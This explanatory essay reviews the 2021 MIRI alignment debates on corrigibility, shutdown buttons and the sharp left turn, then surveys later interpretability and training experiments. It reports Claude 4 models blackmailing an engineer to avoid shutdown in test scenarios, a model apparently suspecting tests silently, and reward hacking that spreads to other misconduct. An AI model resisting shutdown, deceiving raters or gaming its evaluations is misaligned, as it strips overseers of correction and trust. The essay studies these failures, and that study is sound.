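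### A planner that only solves hypothetical problems

Ngo agreed that an AI needs this sort of reasoning to make good plans. But he distinguished between an AI that reasons about how to reach a goal and one that uses the reasoning to pursue goals of its own. He imagined a planner that is given a hypothetical situation and a goal, and writes a plan that would achieve the goal in that situation, without trying to change the actual world.

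Yudkowsky granted that such a system was possible in principle and would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". He worried that training an AI on hypothetical problems might not produce one that cares only about hypothetical problems. A plan that would kill its operators in an imagined world might also kill them in the real one. And if the operators gave the planner the real world as its hypothetical situation, it would become the dangerous system they had been trying to avoid, without any internal change. They would have to do this, or something close to it, to get a usable plan.

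Soares expected readers to object that describing a plan is different from carrying it out. Yudkowsky accepted that the two differ, but said the difference amounted to one line of code. He had already argued that a superintelligence designing nanomachines is no safer if people read its DNA sequences and retype them into an email than if it sends them to a laboratory itself.

Ngo then suggested that part of a plan helps the people who carry it out, and part works against them. He conceded that the two parts are not fundamentally different and cannot be separated, but thought training could make the harmful part much smaller. For example, developers might let the AI give only a short, high-level description of its plan, which would leave less room for manipulation. Yudkowsky replied that he could write a very safe program that printed a message telling Ngo to save the world. He asked why, if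 a short plan would work, people had not already thought of it. He argued that whatever made the plan hard to find would also make the system that found it dangerous.

This was the background to Ngo's question about a planner that spends 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating people. Yudkowsky considered such a planner lethal if the problem was to design nanomachines. By then Ngo had conceded that people can say little about how an extremely capable system does its work, and have to reason mainly from the work itself. He kept his claim for systems just capable enough to do research that people can't. He pointed out that humans are not perfect consequentialists, and that the culture they grow up in changes how far they fall short. He suggested that early AGIs might fall short too, in ways their developers had chosen.

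Yudkowsky thought such quirks already begin to fade at the level of Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. A useful AI would also have to be noticeably better than people at designing nanomachines.

Ngo later summarized Yudkowsky as saying that no training method could produce the 99-to-1 split. Yudkowsky replied that he meant only that the methods people find first, in the short time before somebody else destroys the world, will not produce it. This is a more modest claim, and research could prove it wrong.

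### From theorems to alignment research

The two men agreed most about mathematics. Yudkowsky described how a fairly shallow AI might prove the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. It would memorize a great many proof patterns by setting itself problems, and make up for its lack of understanding with an enormous search. Human mathematicians pursue goals when they prove smaller results on the way to a larger one, but a separate search program, like the one in DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero, might give the AI direction without it having to think about itself. Yudkowsky was not sure that this would work or be safe, but it was consistent with his model of intelligence.

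Yudkowsky said that if a machine-readable proof were enough to save the world, he would immediately make this the main line of research. His example was aliens who would hand over an aligned superintelligence in exchange for the proof. Ngo was hoping for more than this, an AI that understands mathematics, and perhaps some other sciences, more deeply than people do. Yudkowsky later commented on Ngo's written case that he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ends, so such a proof would not count against his view.

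Yudkowsky thought AI that does science would be harder to make safe than AI that proves theorems, for three reasons. People have to understand and judge a scientific result, whereas a computer can check a formal proof. A scientist also has to form hypotheses about the real world, so the AI must model that world. And a scientist who runs experiments has to search for ones whose results will distinguish between hypotheses, which is already a form of planning. He therefore placed an AI that only studies existing data, such as records from a particle collider it neither built nor ran, between a theorem prover and an active scientist. He still thought such an AI might become an active scientist internally if training happened to find that solution, and he knew of no way to save the world with it.

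Ngo saw no sharp boundary here. He argued that a file of collider results is very different from the sights and sounds that reach a mind controlling its own body, and that an AI that can run a few experiments might be far from able to run a company. Yudkowsky replied that the important thing is the machinery needed to do something at all. He said that people in the 16th century would have found it almost as hard to make one mRNA vaccine as to make a hundred million.

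He did think that an AI trained only on subjects like mathematics, and about as intelligent as a "village idiot", would probably not destroy the world, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level. Ngo thought people could fairly safely ask questions of an AI noticeably above human level if its training tasks had not resembled taking over the world.

Their next example was nanotechnology. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had recently become very good at predicting how proteins fold, without any broad understanding of the world. Ngo asked what made it so much harder to design tiny machines that assemble themselves into a computer. Yudkowsky thought this might be a crux for him. He did not think the two tasks needed the same kinds of thinking. If they did, people could perhaps use an AlphaFold 3 to design nanomachines, and it would be just as safe as AlphaFold 2. He considered whether an AI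 might build nanomachines as a beaver builds dams, with specialized skills and no general ability to learn, and answered "Perhaps, but not by default".

Alignment research was harder still, for the reasons he had given at the start. Ngo regarded it as a particularly hard scientific problem. Yudkowsky said it wasn't a scientific problem, except in that it involves some science, and wondered whether this was their main disagreement. He did not explain the difference further in that exchange. Relying on people to judge the results is a serious obstacle, though, because researchers who can't solve alignment may not recognize a wrong solution.

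### Ngo's written case

Ngo had spent most of the debate questioning Yudkowsky's views, so on 25 September he circulated a document setting out his own. He noted that AI had beaten people at chess and Go, and had largely mastered protein folding, with systems that were useless for almost anything else. He expected this pattern to continue, with AI becoming superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many office jobs and many types of scientific research before AGI arrived.

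He also rejected a sharp division between memorizing patterns and real intelligence. He argued that to memorize more patterns, a network has to represent them abstractly and use some parts to infer others, which gradually builds a model of the world. Yudkowsky agreed but thought systems like GPT-3 might stop improving before they reached human depth, as earlier designs had. Ngo admitted that he had been closer to Yudkowsky's position before the GPT models came out, so he deserved less credit for explaining their success.

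Ngo doubted that humans had acquired a fundamentally new way of thinking since splitting from chimpanzees, because the split was fairly recent in evolutionary terms and the two species' brains are very similar. He attributed the gap in ability to our bigger brains, our rich culture, and small adaptations that help us learn from others, such as infants' attention to language. On this view, chimpanzees have a reasonably general intelligence that evolution never directed towards science. Ngo argued that an AI trained only to answer questions might similarly be bad at influencing the world, and that teaching it to do so would be more like teaching science to a chimpanzee than like teaching an adult a new subject.

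Barnes objected that predicting the world and influencing it seem much more alike than surviving among chimpanzees and doing science are. This is a good objection, because an AI that can accurately predict what an action would cause already has much of what it needs to choose actions.

Ngo worried most about AI that developers reward for achieving long-term goals in rich environments. He thought this was a long way off, because feedback from the real world is slow and good artificial environments are hard to make. He was less worried about AI that developers train on text and video or reward for completing limited tasks. Yudkowsky agreed that limiting the tasks could help. But he did not expect a shortage of good environments to hold developers back for long, because setting a hard problem usually takes less effort than solving it.

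By the end of the document, Ngo rated the risk from AI higher than he had before the debate. He had become less hopeful about governments, but had found Yudkowsky's arguments about consequentialism less convincing than he expected.

Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to the subject on 4 October, in their discussion of scientific reasoning. Ngo argued that narrow AI would soon be better at research than people of low intelligence. He said such people have the same general kind of mind as Einstein, so it would be a strange coincidence if narrow AI's limits fell in the small gap between them. Yudkowsky replied that the limits probably lay below both. He thought GPT-3 was "just Not Science Yet", even compared with what he called publication factories, which produce academic papers without real progress.

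Looking for a test, Ngo asked what it would mean if a later GPT could hold its own in a debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky said it could do that without being able to do science if it was repeating points from the internet. He also had little faith in peer review, so narrow AI could publish well-reviewed papers without contradicting his view. Ngo pointed out that this made it harder to find a test whose result they would predict differently.

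Ngo defended pattern recognition further in his later interview with Filan. He said that scientists rely heavily on metaphors and intuitions from other fields, and that he was attracted to the idea that explicit reasoning is itself a kind of pattern matching. If so, AI might get from shallow to deep thinking without passing any obvious boundary. Researchers would then have more useful systems to work with, but would find it harder to tell when to stop.

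### Shah's three proposals

On 6 November, in Shah and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky asked what it would actually look like for a safely narrow AI to help with alignment research. Shah gave three examples:

- **Naming neurons.** An AI assistant examines a network, experiments on it and labels its parts in terms people understand, using phrases, pictures or whole paragraphs. Researchers can then work out more easily how the parts combine.
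- **Writing readable code.** An assistant goes further and rewrites the network as an efficient program, for example in the language Python, that people can follow.
- **Searching for bad behaviour.** An assistant looks for inputs that would make another AI do something people consider bad. Developers either train the AI on those inputs or use them to test whether their other safety methods have worked.

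Shah thought an AI could become very good at connecting a network's internal activity with human concepts without being very general or consequentialist.

Yudkowsky replied that people use the phrase "AIs helping us with alignment" for three different things. The first is an AI clever enough to hand over a textbook of working solutions, which he said would kill everyone. The second is help with literature reviews, which he considered safe but too weak to matter. If that were enough, he said, people should already be trying to spend $50 million on it. The third is new ways of training AI to translate a network's numbers into language. Shah said he meant the third.

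Yudkowsky had ideas of that kind himself. He guessed that about 5% of such ideas work, so testing 60 of his own might produce three successes. But he thought success would only give people better evidence that an AI was planning to kill them, with no way to make it stop. Shah pointed out that training an AI against the bad behaviour an assistant finds does change the AI. Yudkowsky thought the easy fixes would remove the warning signs but not the underlying problem.

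Shah concluded that they really disagreed about how hard alignment is. Soares was not convinced, because he suspected Shah had not yet understood which problems Yudkowsky thought would remain even if networks were more transparent.

### How far the proposals have come

Researchers have since made progress on putting a network's internal activity into words. When a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), says that the company's earlier tools for studying activations taught it a great deal but had complex outputs. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained AI to describe activations in ordinary English.

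Their method uses two language models. One receives an activation and writes a description of it, and the other predicts the original numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, on the theory that a description must contain the important information if another model can rebuild the activation from it. The researchers measured success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the average squared error divided by the variance of the activations. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The models scored about 0.3 to 0.4 after preliminary training on text summaries, and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

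The researchers also tested whether the descriptions were related to what the model did next. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The description at the end of that line suggested that the model was already planning to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, turned both versions back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

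The descriptions sometimes include false details, such as naming a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty, though the general theme is usually right. The main training objective doesn't require them to be readable or true. They describe what a model represents at one moment, whereas Shah proposed lasting labels for its parts. The models that write and read the descriptions start out as copies of the model under study, so they are not much weaker than it, although they do only one narrow job.

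Shah's idea of rewriting a network as readable code sets a much higher standard. The program would have to reproduce everything important that the network does, including on unusual inputs. Natural language autoencoders leave 20–40% of the variance unexplained at a single layer, and they do not describe how the model gets from one layer to the next. Even a much better description of this kind would not be a program to run in place of the network.

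The search for bad behaviour is closer to practical use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the descriptions to AI agents investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned for an earlier study. These agents were better at finding the root cause than agents with other tools, and could do so without seeing the data that had caused the problem. During checks on Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions also revealed cases where the model appeared to suspect a test but did not say so. This matters for Shah's proposal because a model that recognizes a test might behave well only during the test. The researchers could not directly confirm what the model believed, but signs of suspicion were more common in tests than in ordinary use, and less common when they made the tests more realistic.

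People can at least check some of this work without trusting the AI that did it. If an assistant claims that a certain input makes a model misbehave, they can try the input, but it is harder to check that the assistant has found every such input.

One case from the same checks is relevant to Yudkowsky's claim that seeing a problem would not help people fix it. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user was not a native English speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. Seeing the problem did help here, but developers already knew how to correct bad data, and Yudkowsky was worried about faults that nobody knows how to fix.

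## Would good behaviour learned by weaker systems carry over to stronger ones?

After describing his three proposals on 6 November 2021, Shah asked Yudkowsky for a concrete story in which a company builds a superintelligence that turns out to have bad goals. Shah accepted that such an AI could kill everyone, but how training would have given it bad goals seemed vague to him.

In Shah and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky answered by imagining a scaled-up MuZero. Its developers train it to play every video game, predict text and images, solve puzzles and carry out tasks with robots. It gets better at planning from the games and learns about people from the text they wrote. It learns that some of its tasks depend on people and starts trying to manipulate them, much as a system playing Super Mario Bros. learns to stomp on creatures in its way. The developers recognize the warning sign but can only hide it,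 and meanwhile AGI becomes easier for others to build.

Shah expected something like this to happen eventually, though perhaps not so fast. But he wanted to know why developers couldn't train the system to do what people consider right.

### Rating replies to messages

Shah gave a hypothetical example in which an AI writes replies to tweets, emails and other messages that a user might have received. The user rates each reply, perhaps by comparing it with another one, and training makes well-rated replies more likely. (OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way a year later.) At this stage the AI is too weak to do much harm with its replies or to fool the people rating them.

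Yudkowsky called such situations "weak-safe". But a pivotal act requires an AI that is powerful and therefore dangerous, and he argued that its situation would differ in ways that none of the training examples had covered. For instance, an AI that can't fool its raters never gets to choose between fooling them and helping them, so their ratings can't teach it which to do. The AI's own thinking would also be different, and whatever the network had learned about steering a weak mind would have to steer a much stronger one.

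Developers can't close this gap by rating dangerous examples. Yudkowsky imagined them asking an AGI for a billion nanosystems and giving low ratings to the ones that wiped out humanity, but the first of those would kill the raters. Even if the raters survived, they would need some good designs to reward, and they might not be able to tell the good designs from the bad.

Shah agreed that the situations were very different. He saw no particular reason for this training to make a powerful AI safe, but no great reason for it to make the AI unsafe either. It "would not hugely shock" him if what people want was natural enough for an AI to learn from weak-safe examples alone. The next day he stressed that he was not calling such methods safe, only denying that they were "overwhelmingly likely to be unsafe".

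He also used Yudkowsky's comparison of red and blue cars against him. He pointed out that Yudkowsky would correctly reject any claim that training a robot only on blue cars ensures that it drives red ones badly. If driving carries over to a new colour of car, helpfulness might carry over to a new level of ability. But the comparison doesn't show that it will, because being able to fool people could greatly affect whether an AI helps them, whereas a car's colour doesn't affect how to drive it.

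Yudkowsky agreed that some things carry over, but he expected "the optimization to generalize and the corrigibility to fail". He meant that the AI would still be good at reaching goals in new situations but would stop letting people correct it or shut it down. Shah asked why he was so confident.

### Plans that resist interference

Yudkowsky first referred him to an analogy from notes Soares wrote after Ngo's second session with Yudkowsky. Soares compared a good plan to a laser, whose light waves stay in step and reinforce each other. A clumsy plan contains steps that undo each other, such as trading five oranges for two apples and then the two apples for four oranges. A plan that avoids such losses looks as if it came from someone with consistent preferences. Several mathematical theorems support this connection, but they don't determine what the preferences must be. Soares could therefore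 be fairly confident that the steps of a plan able to change the course of history would reinforce each other, without knowing what the plan would aim for.

The laser can hit a small, distant target only if it can refocus in fog and get back on course after meeting a mirror. In this analogy, which Soares admitted was becoming strained, shutting an AI down is like scattering the beam with fog, and changing its goals is like putting a mirror in the way. Developers want a plan that overcomes nearly every obstacle but gives way when they shut the AI down or change its goals. Soares called such a plan "a very unnatural sort of object".

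The analogy explains why an AI determined to reach a fixed target would resist being shut down, but it leaves open whether obedience could be part of the target. In the first session, Ngo had suggested that obedience was as plausible a rough goal for a mind as making paperclips. He thought heavy training might make obedience about as strong as the human survival instinct. People sometimes override that instinct, but he thought obedience of that strength would be a good start.

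Yudkowsky thought paperclips would be much easier to train, but found it hard to explain why. He told Ngo that the only way to explain it might be to have people try to design an AI with a working shutdown button, and show them how each attempt fails.

### The shutdown button

Suppose an AI always chooses the action with the highest expected score. It expects 10 points if it finishes its task and none if somebody presses its shutdown button, so it has a reason to keep people away from the button. If its developers award 12 points for being shut down, it has a reason to get the button pressed. They could instead set the shutdown score to exactly what the AI would have earned by carrying on. The AI would then be indifferent to the button, but it would also bet at terrible odds that nobody will press it, because the adjusted score would make up for its loss if somebody did.

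Researchers at MIRI and guests at its workshops looked for a design that would let people shut the AI down without giving it a reason to make them do so. Soares told Shah they had hoped to show that the conflict between corrigibility and effective planning was only superficial, but "we failed." Under some of the designs, the AI would try to persuade people to shut it down, and under others it would make absurd bets like the one above. Still other designs were not corrigible at all. One such AI would forcibly upload its operator's mind, destroying the original, then consult the copy and ignore any protests from the operator's colleagues.

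Shah suggested cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI starts out unsure what people want and treats their behaviour as evidence. It asks useful questions and avoids irreversible actions while it is uncertain. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI would defer to people only while it still had something to learn from them. After that it would refuse correction, which would be fatal unless it had learned the right goal. He said that he would also ask a lot of questions if he woke up in an alien world, even though he isn't corrigible.

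Shah agreed that this AI would not let people shut it down. He had been using "corrigibility" partly to mean the ability to learn what people want. Yudkowsky, who had introduced the term, meant whatever stops an AI from wanting to kill its makers after they have built it slightly wrong. They agreed that an AI could learn what people want and still be an effective planner, but this doesn't protect anyone if the learning goes wrong.

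It is hard to say how much MIRI's failures prove. A commenter on *I’m sure Eliezer has written about this previously*, a LessWrong question about corrigibility, thought researchers had done only a tiny fraction of the work that would justify giving up. Another commenter said Yudkowsky probably thinks corrigibility has a fairly simple core, simpler than human values as a whole. He expects it to be hard to learn from human-labelled examples because a mind that defers to others is so unusual.

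The designs also assumed an AI that maximizes an explicit score, which a trained network may not do. Shah said that his relative optimism came mostly from doubting that an AGI must be coherent enough to rule out corrigibility. Yudkowsky had heard this objection before, and complained to Ngo that when the designs fail, people propose a good optimizer that doesn't use scores. He thought that whatever made such a system good at optimizing would have the same structure underneath. He may be right, but the failure of designs that use scores can't establish that.

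### What natural selection got

Yudkowsky also argued from evolution. Natural selection favours genetic fitness, roughly an animal's success in passing on its genes, either directly or through relatives. But it produced people who want good food and sex, because in their ancestors' surroundings these wants usually led to more descendants. People now use contraceptives and build Moon rockets without considering how either affects their genetic fitness. Their abilities have carried over to the modern world, but their desires are now much less closely linked to genetic fitness. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to produce something similar, an AI whose goals match the developers' wishes in training but differ from them later.

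Ngo had objected in September that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so it was not surprising that they didn't pursue it. On 13 November Shah made the related argument that an AGI will probably already understand human concepts from everything it has read by the time developers train it on human ratings. "Is it really so shocking", he asked, if training connects those concepts to its goals in the right way? He would not have predicted this for GPT-3, because it didn't know the relevant concepts.

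The conversation ended the next day without a full answer, which bothered Yudkowsky. In February 2022 he wrote a follow-up that added a second reason for expecting bad goals. Even if an AI learned exactly what produces the ratings, this would include the raters' biases and mistakes. If it then found a way to trick people into giving high ratings, or to seize control of the rating system, it would correctly conclude that this scored well, and more experiments would confirm it. He said he had suggested in about 2001 that an AI should learn people's true values from their faulty feedback, but he had never found a reliable way to do it.

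Given Yudkowsky's two reasons, training succeeds only if the AI learns what the raters meant, rather than exactly what they rewarded or something else that happened to match their ratings. Shah thought better supervision could help. Two copies of an AI might debate a question before a human judge, starting with mathematics and working up to pivotal acts, so that each copy would help the judge catch the other's errors. Yudkowsky asked what the judge should do if each copy said the other's plan was murderous. But he mostly doubted that systems trained on text would learn to design important new things before some other AI ended the world, so he and Shah spent little time on whether debate would correct the raters' mistakes.

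### Argument and intuition

At the end of the November talks, Shah complained that the case against him was circular. Whenever he asked why an AI would have bad goals, he was told what a very capable AI would do if it had them. He could think of better arguments himself, such as that only a tiny fraction of possible goals are good, and that an AI with a bad goal might behave well until it could take over. He understood why such arguments made failure possible, but not why they made it nearly certain. Earlier, in a deliberately uncharitable view, he had described a "Murphy bias" in which people assume the worst will happen unless someone has an ironclad argument that it won't.

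Yudkowsky replied with an analogy to rocket engineering. The forces in a rocket are so large compared with the strength of its materials that it will explode unless the designers get everything right. When they misunderstand something, the rocket doesn't turn out to be stronger or less damaged than they expected. He argued that a realistic researcher should therefore be pessimistic enough to be pleasantly surprised about as often as unpleasantly. Soares suggested that the optimists might think this was one of the many problems that turn out to be easy.

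Yudkowsky also described himself as a time-traveller from a world where early hopes for alignment had failed. TurnTrout, commenting on *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment plans*, objected that this leads readers to believe in a disaster because of testimony from a survivor who doesn't exist. The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to the comparison with rockets, which really have exploded many times. The problem with that comparison is that nobody has a similar record for the goals of superhuman AI.

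In MIRI's open discussion the following February, Vaniver and Shah discussed Yudkowsky's complaint that optimists imagine systems with incompatible properties. Vaniver gave a mathematical example of how such false hope can arise. Half of all whole numbers are even and half are odd, so someone who treats these properties as independent will estimate that a quarter of numbers are both, when none are. Shah replied that the same mistake can make people too pessimistic. Half of whole numbers are even and a quarter are divisible by four. Multiplying these shares gives an eighth, but a quarter of numbers have both properties.

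Vaniver was more worried about what happens when people search for a solution, because they may settle on one without noticing that its parts are incompatible. Shah didn't think he was reasoning that way. The exchange identified a real mistake that optimists can make, but didn't show that Shah had made it.

Anyone can examine some of Yudkowsky's arguments. For example, human ratings do contain systematic errors, and many different goals can lead to the same behaviour in training. His confidence that corrigibility will fail depends much more on an intuition about how minds work, which he developed over years of failed designs and did not know how to teach. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a later LessWrong post defending MIRI's confidence, accepts that readers are basically right to be suspicious of such certainty about something that has never happened, unless those defending it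 address that suspicion directly.

### The sharp left turn

Soares gave the best-known version of the argument in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He predicted that some team's AI will eventually start to generalize so well that it masters fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology without much specific training in them. He expected its good behaviour to turn out to be shallow at the same time, and called this the "sharp left turn". He had in mind an ability like the one that humans have and chimpanzees lack, which the AI could gain without improving its own design.

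Soares described a fictional company called OpenMind to show how this might look from inside a laboratory. The company trains an AI in many games and simulations to pursue goals written in English. The AI learns to let certain characters remove it from a game, to avoid strip-mining in Minecraft and to give the right answers to moral dilemmas. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then the AI's abilities increase rapidly, and it will now deceive people to avoid being shut down.

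Soares explained the difference by comparing general ability to a well that a system slides into. Many different tasks teach an AI the same lessons about how to think accurately and get things done, so training on almost anything pulls it towards general ability. Nothing comparable pulls it towards the goals its developers prefer. Yudkowsky explained this in terms of feedback, in a passage of *AGI Ruin* that Steven Byrnes quotes in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), a review of the dispute. Training corrects an AI's wrong beliefs because they make its predictions fail, but it doesn't correct a wrong goal that fits all the training examples, so the goal causes no problems until later.

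Soares had made an early version of this argument to Shah in November 2021, saying that training problems contain the patterns of good thinking but not the values people want an AI to have. Shah replied that internet text contains a great deal about human values, and that human feedback is fairly close to them. His objection is serious for systems that learn mostly from human writing, but weaker for a system like OpenMind's that learns mostly from games.

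Soares thought alignment was an ordinary scientific problem, perhaps a little trickier than most. He was pessimistic because almost nobody was working on what he considered the hard parts. He said one of his least favourite misconceptions about his views was that he thought alignment was extraordinarily difficult as a technical problem.

### Is evolution a good guide?

Many of the published replies concern the comparison with evolution. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) argued that humans leapt ahead for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. For most of evolutionary history, animals learned a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it was lost when they died. Human abilities grew explosively once people began passing on far more of what they learned. Language models already learn from humanity's accumulated knowledge, so Pope argued that they have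 no similar leap ahead of them. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz objected that explaining one development in human history doesn't make evolution useless as evidence, and that few historical comparisons would survive such a strict standard.

Byrnes agreed with Pope that evolution is a poor model for AI training, but thought Pope had left out part of the explanation for human progress. People pass on ideas, but they also judge which ones make sense and build on those. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, even though nobody gave them new data. Byrnes thought public AI models in early 2025 could not do this to any significant degree without help, and that an AI that could do it in every field would keep discovering options its developers had never considered.

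Byrnes replaced evolution with a fictional designer called Ev, who gives humans their basic drives, tests them in Africa and leaves them alone for 100,000 years. She returns to find them eating ice cream, playing video games and taking drugs to change the appetites she gave them. Their brains are much the same, but their inventions have given them choices that she never tested. Ev is a better comparison than natural selection because she, like an AI developer, can think ahead. But Byrnes acknowledged that developers can also supervise their systems, whereas Ev was away. He was mostly pessimistic about whether people could keep up with an AI that was making its own discoveries.

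Other writers reverse Soares's claim and argue that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. Byrnes summarizes the case, which he attributes to Pope and Beren Millidge, with the example of a super-plague, which he opposes even though he has no idea how to make one. On this view, people often know what they want long before they know how to get it, so an AI that has learned their preferences can apply them to things nobody can do yet. Byrnes replies that this assumes the AI cares about those preferences firmly enough to keep them whatever it later learns.

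A different reply is that developers can aim at the right target, whereas natural selection couldn't point human motives directly at genetic fitness. Joe Carlsmith discussed this in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, which critiques a central argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He pointed out that today's AI systems have to understand ideas such as honesty and helpfulness very early in their development. He accepted that an AI can understand an idea without caring about it, but thought that early understanding makes the idea more likely to shape what the AI wants.

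Ngo and Shah made this point in 2021, and it is stronger now that developers have systems that understand such concepts. It seriously weakens the comparison with evolution, because we can't learn from human history what happens when a learner already understands the intended goal during training. It does less to answer Yudkowsky's worry about faulty ratings, because an AI may understand honesty well and still learn that its raters prefer flattery.

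### What each side would expect to see

Soares expected AI systems to do increasingly well on tests of alignment before the sharp left turn, which he thought would give people a false sense of security. He wrote in advance that he would not be reassured by a language model that answers moral questions as well as it answers other questions. A deeper technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind. So might certain advances in ability without a sharp left turn, but he could not say which ones and hoped to recognize them when they came. He admitted this was inconvenient, because people who doubted him would probably keep doing so until it was too late.

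Yudkowsky hoped for some earlier evidence. In November 2021, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, was trying to teach a model to recognize nonviolent text. He thought moving the model far enough from its training examples might reveal what it had learned in place of nonviolence. MIRI also expected capable systems to resist changes to their goals. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* quotes MIRI as saying that well-informed people in the 2000s would already have predicted the resistance that researchers observed in Claude 3 Opus in 2024.

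Shah expected AI's thinking to progress gradually from shallow rules to real planning. If he is right that training works better once a model understands the relevant concepts, more capable models should behave as trained in a wider range of unfamiliar situations. Any failures should also appear gradually.

Both sides would therefore predict good behaviour in familiar situations. They differ more about a model that gains an option it never had in training, such as deceiving its raters without being caught or preventing its developers from retraining it. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect a sufficiently capable model to take that option when it served the model's goals, even if its training had seemed to work. Shah thought there was a real chance that it would not.

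## What have experiments since 2021 shown about training that carries over?

Developers now train models partly on people's ratings, as Shah suggested, and these models know far more about human values than GPT-3 did. Researchers can therefore train a model to behave well or badly in one kind of situation and see how it behaves in another.

In an early experiment in 2023, OpenAI had weaker models supervise the training of stronger ones, as a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than themselves. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) mentions a later project in which Claude looked for better ways for weaker models to supervise stronger ones. Experiments from 2026 are more directly relevant to the 2021 dispute because they test models in situations quite unlike their training, including some in which the model can act as well as talk.

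### Advice, dilemmas and blackmail

Anthropic's Claude 4 models were close to a test of Shah's example. Most of their training in good behaviour consisted of rated conversations that didn't involve using software tools. This had been enough for models that people mainly talked to. But in fictional scenarios where Claude 4 models could send emails on their own, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to stop the company from shutting them down.

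In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would prevent this. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved an average of 22% of the time across three kinds of scenario, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Sonnet 4's main training on text ended before Anthropic published its work on such scenarios, so the training text could not have included that work.

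The researchers first had Claude write many scenarios much like the tests, and trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the AI resisted temptation. Misbehaviour fell only to 15%. They then got better responses by adding instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to people, and deleted those instructions before training. The AI in these responses more often reasoned about its values, and training on them reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

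Another dataset looked very different from the tests. In it, a user asks for advice about a reasonable goal that they could reach by breaking a norm or evading oversight. Claude gives a thoughtful answer that fits its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Claude faces no temptation itself and takes no action.

| Extra training for Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
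|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, with good behaviour | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Near-copies with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated audit for other kinds of misconduct. They concluded that training on near-copies had not reduced misalignment on this audit, while the model that learned from the advice did best overall. Released models showed a similar contrast. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies, and its blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

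The results depended a lot on the quality of the advice. Claude had revised each answer using the relevant part of the constitution. When the researchers left out this step, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly lower than with no extra training.

They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. A large set of these texts cut the rate on the blackmail test from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. That reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour, so it was not a hard test of whether the benefit would last.

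The result for near-copies resembles Soares's story about OpenMind, whose staff saw their AI behave well in training and concluded that alignment was easy. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on the test makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. The result for advice fits Shah's expectations better. A model that already understood honesty and oversight needed training on only a little text, in a different setting, to act on those ideas.

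Good behaviour learned in conversation can extend to action, since the advice was also conversation. The original failure seems to have happened because the earlier conversations lacked the right content, not because the step from talking to acting was an obstacle in itself.

Kutasov and colleagues doubt that Claude 4's training had rewarded anything like blackmail. They think the training left gaps, and that the model fell back on how AIs behave in stories in its pretraining data. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one scenario when they gave the AI a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation. Someone who shares Shah's view could therefore attribute the blackmail to gaps in training that the developers later fixed. Yudkowsky's supporters could reply that the developers knew what they were looking for, could tell a good answer from a bad one, and could safely try as often as they liked.

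### Good and bad traits that spread

Narrow training can change a model far more than its developers intend. For example, models trained to write insecure code can also behave badly in conversations unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven, and a model may answer some questions much worse than others. They could partly predict these differences from the model's internal activity before the narrow training, so some of the pattern must have come from what the model had already learned.

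The effect also varies with the training. Anthropic had reported that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks during its own training went on to misbehave in other ways. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, studied the same question with training outside a company's production system. A commenter on the post about it pointed out that misalignment was rare on every test except one about framing a colleague, and that the error bars were fairly wide. Cheating can spread to other misconduct, but these results don't show that it usually spreads far.

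*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) tested whether good traits spread as well. The researchers wrote realistic conversations that pressured a model to be dishonest, overconfident or unfair, or to resist correction. They mixed a small amount of this material into ordinary reinforcement learning and compared the resulting model with one given the same amount of training without it.

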